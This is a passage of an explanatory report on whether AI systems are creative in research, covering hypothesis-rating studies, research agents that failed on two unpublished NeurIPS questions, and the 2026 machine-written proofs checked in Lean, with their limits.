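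These ratings don't show whether the hypotheses are true, because nobody tested them. They also don't show whether the ideas were new to science, because the scientists rated novelty relative to the puzzle and background given to the model. The ratings can't be compared with human performance, because the scientists didn't rate human hypotheses on the same scales. Each scientist received five hypotheses chosen to be as different as possible, which hides how repetitive the full set was. People, not the model, found the puzzles, and choosing a good question is a large part of creative research.

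The ratings may also favour familiar ideas. Scientists rated hypotheses that resembled their own as less novel but more feasible and more likely to be true, and were more willing to adopt them. A hypothesis's likelihood of being true affected their willingness about two and a half times as much as its novelty did. This is a sensible way to choose next year's experiment, but an idea that would transform a field might well score poorly.

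Automated judges were worse: none of the three language models that rated the hypotheses had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings, and they scored nearly everything slightly above the middle. Bao and colleagues then trained a 14-billion-parameter model on the scientists' preferences. Given two biology hypotheses, it picked the one the scientist considered more novel 69% of the time. For comparison, two reviewers of conference papers agree on which of two papers is better about 61% of the time. A harness could use such a model to rank ideas, but the model has learned the scientists' preference for familiar ideas as well as their expertise.

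### Agents on open-ended research questions

An idea's value often becomes clear only when someone works on it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas a language model can adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data in a table have changed so much that a model's predictions may no longer be reliable.

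Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and access to graphics processors for experiments. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's work as a conference reviewer would.

| Criterion | Personas | Change detector |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
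| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

The agents did all the engineering, including repairing crashed machines and running hundreds of experiments. Both reviewers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early approaches.

The agents had trouble testing those hypotheses. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The detector agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, using small experiments on artificially altered data, and then argued that no such detector could exist. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap". The agents' search generated promising candidates but evaluated them so crudely that it may have discarded good ones. If a small experiment detects a real effect only 30% of the time, an agent that tests two correct hypotheses this way will reject both 49% of the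 time.

The agents did no better when they learned that their papers were weak. The AI reviewers available to them identified many of the same flaws as the human experts, and their own reviewing program never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They could have given the question to a fresh copy of the model with no record of the failed attempts, but they rarely did. They corrected details but never started over, and they finished with more than half of their money unspent.

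Kirgis and colleagues attribute the failure to poor judgement, weak backtracking and a lack of creative problem solving. Some of their coauthors disagree about creativity, and blame faulty reasoning or a tendency to get stuck on early conclusions. Poor judgement has the most direct evidence, since the agents ran tests that experts found inadequate and then abandoned ideas that experts found promising. It is harder to tell whether the agents lacked better ideas later on or didn't realise they needed them. The AI reviews mixed the serious flaws with many minor ones, so the agents may have missed the serious ones. Researchers could test this by having an expert point out only the most serious flaw, then checking whether the agent can think of a way round it.

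Models very rarely propose null hypotheses, and the largely negative results that both agents ended with are not an exception. A scientist who proposes a null hypothesis has a reason to expect no effect, whereas these agents arrived at a null result after weak experiments found nothing.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew they were grading an AI's work. The agents also had to deliver a paper, so they couldn't just report that they had failed. Kirgis and colleagues got a similar result when they repeated the detector study with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness, although this agent spent its whole budget in just over two days. Newer models may do better, since Opus 5 scored far higher than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on ARC-AGI-3, which also rewards good exploration.

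### Is a model's novelty only derivative?

Budd and Scarfe argue that language models lack something deeper than judgement. Next-token training rewards a model for reproducing its training text, and a model that did this perfectly would only recite. On this view, real models write new text because they can't store all of their training text and have to compress it, so their novelty is a by-product of failed copying. Someone who made mistakes while writing out *The Lord of the Rings* from memory would technically produce a new book, but few people would consider that creative.

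Budd and Scarfe illustrate what copying leaves out with Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved images by repeatedly choosing their favourite among several variants. Each image was produced by a small neural network, and changing individual parameters in the network for a skull could open its mouth or make an eye wink. When researchers trained the same kind of network to reproduce such an image directly, the picture was almost identical, but the network had none of this orderly structure. They conclude that a system trained only on finished works doesn't learn how the ideas in them developed, so it can't extend those ideas when there is nothing similar to copy.

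They also cite two tests of language models. The first measured how easily a program could rebuild a text from snippets found elsewhere. Text by ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Llama 2 was consistently easier to rebuild than text by human authors. In the second, reasoning models solved up to 77.7% of a set of abstract visual puzzles, compared with 73% for people, but the models' correct answers relied more often on a rule other than the intended one. Both tests used models that are now old. The first also measured wording rather than ideas, so a new theorem written in standard phrases would score low.

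The argument about copying applies mainly to next-token training. In reinforcement learning, a model can earn its reward with a solution that doesn't appear in any text, as the models that learned to program Manufactoria did. A by-product of training can also be a real ability, just as some people can prove theorems even though evolution didn't select for it.

Critics of Budd and Scarfe's position usually reply that people also invent by recombining existing ideas, since even Shakespeare and Newton built on earlier work. Budd and Scarfe answer that an inspired person understands where the borrowed ideas came from and deliberately develops them further, while a derivative system pieces them together without much understanding. Their distinction is hard to test because researchers have no agreed way to measure such understanding.

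The reply shows that recombination can be creative, but not that a model can tell which combinations are worth having. In 2019, GPT-2 wrote a few passable lines of verse among many pages of nonsense, and a person had to find them. The output of today's models needs much less sifting, but the agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied were still poor at recognising which of their ideas deserved more work.

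Budd and Scarfe also say, more practically, that a creative process should produce good results systematically. A monkey that typed *Hamlet* by chance could not do it again. Evolutionary harnesses do much better by this standard, because rerunning the prompts that produced their record-breaking programs usually gave fairly good programs again. Budd and Scarfe published their essay in January 2026, before most of that year's machine-made proofs.

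## What do the mathematical results of 2026 show?

In 2026, AI companies published machine-written proofs for hundreds of open mathematical problems. An open problem tests creative search better than a request for a hypothesis does. If nobody has solved it, the solution can't be in the model's training data. People can also check a proof without waiting for an experiment.

However, a problem may seem open only because its published solution is hard to find. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Paul Erdős. But the model had found solutions that already existed in the literature, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. The mathematician Thomas Bloom called the claim a "dramatic misrepresentation", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years*.

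### From one disproof to 372 results

OpenAI was more careful in May 2026, when it announced that a model had disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Bloom and other mathematicians reviewed the disproof, which uses algebraic number theory to arrange the points. Will Sawin of Princeton soon found a better arrangement with the same approach. He, Bloom and their colleagues also used similar techniques on another open problem, the sum-product conjecture, so the model's idea was useful beyond the problem it was meant for.

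Mediafax's *OpenAI susține că a rezolvat o problemă matematică* reports a study from November in which a different model, GPT-5.5 Pro, reproduced the disproof by itself in eight attempts. If GPT-5.5 Pro had no access to the published proof, this partly meets Budd and Scarfe's demand that a creative process produce good results systematically.

In August, OpenAI released ten more results. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* credits the arguments to the model and says that people helped to prepare the manuscripts and the Lean versions. Each result cost less than $2,000, but Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI didn't say how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them.

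The release of 6 October was much larger and included the number of problems attempted. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, out of about 4,000 that OpenAI gave to an unreleased model. OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372, which is about 234 problems, or 6% of those attempted. It claims solutions to special cases of another 27% of the 372. Success rates like this depend heavily on the choice of problems. An earlier OpenAI announcement gave a rate of 45%, while AlphaProof Nexus solved 9 of 353.

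Only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples. A program can sometimes find a counterexample by testing many candidates, but no amount of testing proves a statement about infinitely many cases. Most of the results are general proofs or disproofs, so the model can't have found them just by testing candidates.

According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this cost $100 to $1,000 per result. If the failed attempts used as much computing power on average, the whole trial would have used 12,000 hours. That would be about 32 hours and $1,000 to $11,000 for each published result.

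### The famous claims

Several claims about more famous problems came separately. The table gives the latest reported state of each.

| Claim | Source and date | State of checking |
|---|---|---|
| The Navier–Stokes equations for fluids can break down | OpenAI, 8 September | Lean accepts a proof, but it differs from the one in the paper |
| The zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8 | OpenAI, 6 October | Lean accepts the proof, and an outsider has repeated the check |
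| The Kakeya conjecture holds in every dimension | OpenAI, 26 October | Published, with a partial Lean proof |
| The Exponential Time Hypothesis is false | OpenAI and Anthropic, October | Other researchers already build on both disproofs |
| Yang–Mills theory is mathematically sound | OpenAI, 26 October | OpenAI has not released the proof |
| The Riemann hypothesis is true | A mathematician at Anthropic, November | Published in Lean, still under assessment |
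| The exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4 | OpenAI, 24 November | Lean covers a version without division |
| A circuit needs more than linear size to find duplicates | Outsiders found it in the matrix paper, reported 4 December | No full Lean check or formal review |

The Navier–Stokes result was the first claimed AI solution to a problem with a million-dollar prize. In Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, a mathematician compares it to the chess computer Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997.

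Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes the claims of 26 October. The Kakeya conjecture is about how little space a thin needle needs to turn, and mathematicians had already proved it in up to three dimensions. OpenAI claims to have proved that the mathematical framework exists for Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe elementary particles. A committee of five physicists is holding back the 1,147-page proof until it is convinced the proof is correct. Nobody else can assess the claim before then, so it is not yet evidence of anything.

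The matrix result concerns how the work of multiplying two n × n matrices grows with n. The standard method needs about n³ multiplications, and many researchers expected the best possible method to need only slightly more than n². OpenAI claims that the true exponent is 9/4, or 2.25. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, explains that this claim combines two results. In October, OpenAI showed that methods can get arbitrarily close to 9/4 when the entries are complex numbers, and several mathematicians have since proved this themselves or extended it. In the November paper, OpenAI claims that no method can achieve a lower exponent, but no specialist had publicly assessed that part by the end of the month.

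Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* reports a competing claim by the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun that the exponent is 2, so at least one of the two claims must be wrong.

### What Lean checks and what it misses

A proof in ordinary language needs expert readers. OpenAI tried its model on ten research problems that specialists had set for the First Proof challenge, and warned in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is hard to establish without such readers. Lean removes much of this work. A person or a model rewrites the argument as steps small enough for a computer to check, and Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps.

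Until recently, this translation took too long to be practical for most research. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Anthropic's agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days in September, and that by November the company could do it in 30 hours. The start-up Axiom Math translated the classification of finite simple groups, a proof that spans tens of thousands of pages. It says it found 96 errors, all minor, in 47 published papers while translating the proof into Lean.

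Leech and colleagues say that 42% of OpenAI's October results came with a complete Lean proof. Quanta Magazine puts the share at about a third, perhaps because it counts differently. The results without a complete Lean proof need more caution, and OpenAI calls the collection "raw research data". Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts on algebraic geometry, none of which had a Lean proof, because of a sign error. It had also repaired 14 other proofs, though repairs are normal in new mathematics.

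Even a complete Lean proof can be misleading, because Lean checks the proof but not whether the formal statement means what people think it means. For example, a Lean version of the claim that every odd number n above 5 is the sum of three primes must require three numbers that are prime and add up to n. If someone wrote "or" instead of "and", 2, 2 and 2 would satisfy the statement for every n, and Lean would correctly accept a proof of this trivial statement. When Leech and colleagues wrote their analysis, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in OpenAI's collection matched the original problems. The risk is small for the zeta function, since that statement is only nine lines long and uses a standard definition.

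A correct statement may also cover less than the paper claims. The main theorem of the matrix paper allows division as well as addition, subtraction and multiplication, but the Lean version leaves division out, so Lean has not checked the full theorem. Maier considers this a small difference for the exponent, because Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that allowing division doesn't change the exponent over infinite fields.

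On 6 October, Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his colleagues showed that the Lean code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof doesn't follow the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution. OpenAI says its models may have come up with two different proofs, in which case no computer has checked the one in the paper.

### What was new in the proofs?

The zeta result shows how hard it is to judge originality. The zeros of the Riemann zeta function determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The nontrivial zeros lie in a vertical strip where the real part is between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis says they are all on its centre line, at 1/2. Mathematicians had previously excluded zeros only from a sliver of the strip that gets narrower farther up the strip. OpenAI's 199-page paper excludes them from a quarter of the strip, ruling out real parts above 7/8 and,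 because the zeros are symmetric about the centre line, below 1/8.

As a result, the number of primes below x differs from its predicted value by at most about x^(7/8), ignoring smaller factors. The Riemann hypothesis would lower this bound to about x^(1/2). There are roughly 5 × 10^77 primes below 10^80. The new result limits the error in the predicted count to about 10^70, and the Riemann hypothesis would limit it to about 10^40.

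Leech and colleagues quote a commenter who called the proof's originality "nothing much". The paper containing the proof does prove a new sieve, a tool for filtering primes out of larger sets of numbers, but its stated main contribution is making two existing methods compatible. Yet the number theorist Frank Calegari wrote that "no one ever imagined" such a result without a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University, apparently speaking of the same proof, said it would earn a human "an instant Fields Medal", according to The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026).

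These judgements are compatible because the commenter is assessing the method, while Calegari and Kontorovich are assessing the result. Making two known methods work together is combinational creativity in Boden's terms. It may still have required a long search, since both methods were available to number theorists and nobody had managed to combine them.

The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis gives a better view of how such a combination works. Imagine n on/off switches and a list of rules, each of which mentions at most three switches, such as "switch 1 is on or switch 2 is off". Trying every setting takes 2^n steps. The hypothesis says that any method of finding out whether some setting obeys all the rules needs at least 2^(δn) steps for some fixed δ above 0, as if a fixed share of the switches always had to be tried exhaustively. OpenAI's algorithm instead takes

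`2^(C · n · log log n / √(log n))`

steps, where C is a constant. The fraction multiplied by n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so no fixed δ works.

Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain one of the paper's methods with a small example. There are three switches, with the value 1 for on and 0 for off, and two rules:

- switch 1 or switch 2 is on
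- switch 2 or switch 3 is on

Five of the eight settings obey both rules. If the rules had no switch in common, one could count the settings for each rule separately and multiply the counts, which is much faster in large puzzles, but these rules share switch 2.

The algorithm adds an adjustable number T and changes what the second rule reads. Instead of switch 2, it now reads (1 − T) times switch 2 plus T times switch 3. The total count then becomes

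`5 − 2T`

At T = 0, this is the original puzzle. At T = 1, the second rule depends only on switch 3, so the puzzle splits into two independent parts. The first rule allows three settings of switches 1 and 2, and the second allows one setting of switch 3, so there are 3 × 1 = 3 solutions. From this value and the slope of the line, −2, the algorithm works back to T = 0 and gets 5 without solving the original puzzle directly.

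In large puzzles the line becomes a curve, and the algorithm needs the curve's value and rates of change at several points. Some links between groups of switches also remain, and the algorithm handles these by letting each group share a few totals, such as how many of its switches are on, and going through every combination of totals.

Most of the paper's methods are old, including reconstructing curves from a few points, techniques from coding theory, and ways of splitting up large formulas. Its new idea is to build a family of artificial puzzles around the real one, so that some of them are easy. This resembles the insight about the chessboard with missing corners, which solved the problem by describing it differently.

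The disproof has limited practical effect. Dias and Lima calculate that if C were 3, the algorithm would be faster than trying every setting only for problems with more than about 10^126 switches, whereas the observable universe has roughly 10^80 atoms. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) finds that Anthropic's approach would not help on general problems with fewer than about 2^6000 variables. Many papers relied on the hypothesis, but *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that most of their conclusions survive with slightly weaker exponents under an older hypothesis from 1990.

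Other results seem to depend on a new route to the answer. Hilbert's tenth problem is to find a method that decides whether any given equation has a solution. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no such method exists for whole numbers. They had hoped to extend this result to fractions by defining the whole numbers in terms of fractions in a particular way, but nobody managed it. OpenAI's 62-page proof avoids the definition, though it depends on two other new results from the same release that nobody has confirmed. Liam Price, a 23-year-old without advanced training, used ChatGPT to prove an Erdős conjecture by a method that no human had thought of, according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*.

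The best candidate for a new way of thinking may be the circuit bound that Or Zamir and Ryan Williams found in the matrix paper. The paper establishes how hard it is to check a list for duplicates, then argues that a faster way to multiply matrices would make the check easier than this bound allows. Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026) summarises the report in New Scientist. Earlier bounds for general circuits on such problems grew only in proportion to the length of the list, and researchers had tried to improve on them since the early 1970s. Williams sees a completely new framework for thinking about the limits of computation, but cannot yet explain the method precisely. Zamir is confident that the bound is correct and says that it needs little mathematics beyond what Lean has checked. If others understand the framework and use it elsewhere,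 it could be an example of Boden's transformational creativity.

### How much of this was search?

OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the results, along with summaries of how the model approached them. Leech and colleagues object to OpenAI calling these summaries reasoning traces, because they are heavily compressed. A summary may leave out the failed attempts, and without them readers can't tell whether the model searched.

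OpenAI says almost all the results came from a single agent working from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). This rules out an evolutionary harness like AlphaEvolve's. Any search must have taken place mostly in the agent's own reasoning and tool use.

The model used enough computing to have done a lot of search. Leech and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT Pro produces 1 million to 20 million tokens in three hours. A 60-page paper contains perhaps 50,000, so the model would have produced 20 to 400 times as much text. A model that already knew the proof by intuition wouldn't need that much, but the extra text could also consist of long calculations, repeated checks and new drafts of the same argument.

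The results that impressed mathematicians most are poor evidence of what one agent can do from one prompt. Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?*, reports that several agents worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours and built on earlier human research. OpenAI says the zeta result did not come from its standard procedure either, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more than three hours.

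### Which sceptical claims survive?

If the results stand, language models do more than retrieve solutions from their training data. Retrieval explains the failed announcement of 2025, but not the disproof of May 2026 or the hundreds of proofs that Lean has accepted since. Models also don't always lose track in long arguments. In 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically made a wrong move in River Crossing after about four steps, but the zeta proof is 199 pages long and Lean found no gap in it.

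The view that models only recombine existing human ideas is harder to refute. According to Vedomosti's *FT* (2026), Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London considers the claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis largely a victory for human mathematics because it rests on structures that people built. But almost every human proof also rests on such structures, so this alone doesn't make the machine's work less creative.

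The results provide little evidence about whether models can choose good problems. People had formulated the roughly 4,000 problems that OpenAI posed in October, and had often worked on them for decades, so the model was given questions already known to be worth answering. The circuit bound suggests a weakness here. The paper's abstract mentions it only as part of the argument about matrices, although Zamir thinks it may matter more than the matrix result. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports Zamir's conclusion that people still have to decide which ideas matter. A fairer test would be to ask the model for a list of its most interesting findings, since OpenAI had asked it only for an answer about matrices.

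Another gap is that mathematicians may not understand the proofs. According to Vedomosti's summary of a Financial Times article, one of OpenAI's proofs simplified the research of Dongryul Kim, a number theorist in London, but he doesn't know whether anyone understands the proof. In September, several Fields Medal winners warned that AI's ideas would never fully develop unless mathematicians built on them and connected them to the rest of the field. Marcus du Sautoy of Oxford is more positive about AI, which helped him settle a conjecture he had worked on for 40 years. He thinks he might otherwise have died without knowing the answer.

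The mathematical results come from a field where a computer can check the answer. In November, the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published an 83-page approach to quantum gravity he had developed with GPT-6 Astra, using about 400 million tokens. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised the perseverance behind the work, the physicist Jonathan Oppenheim pointed to problems caused by the AI, and the mathematician Peter Woit called it a publicity stunt. Lean could check the paper's calculations if someone translated them into its language, but it could not determine whether gravity works as the paper describes.
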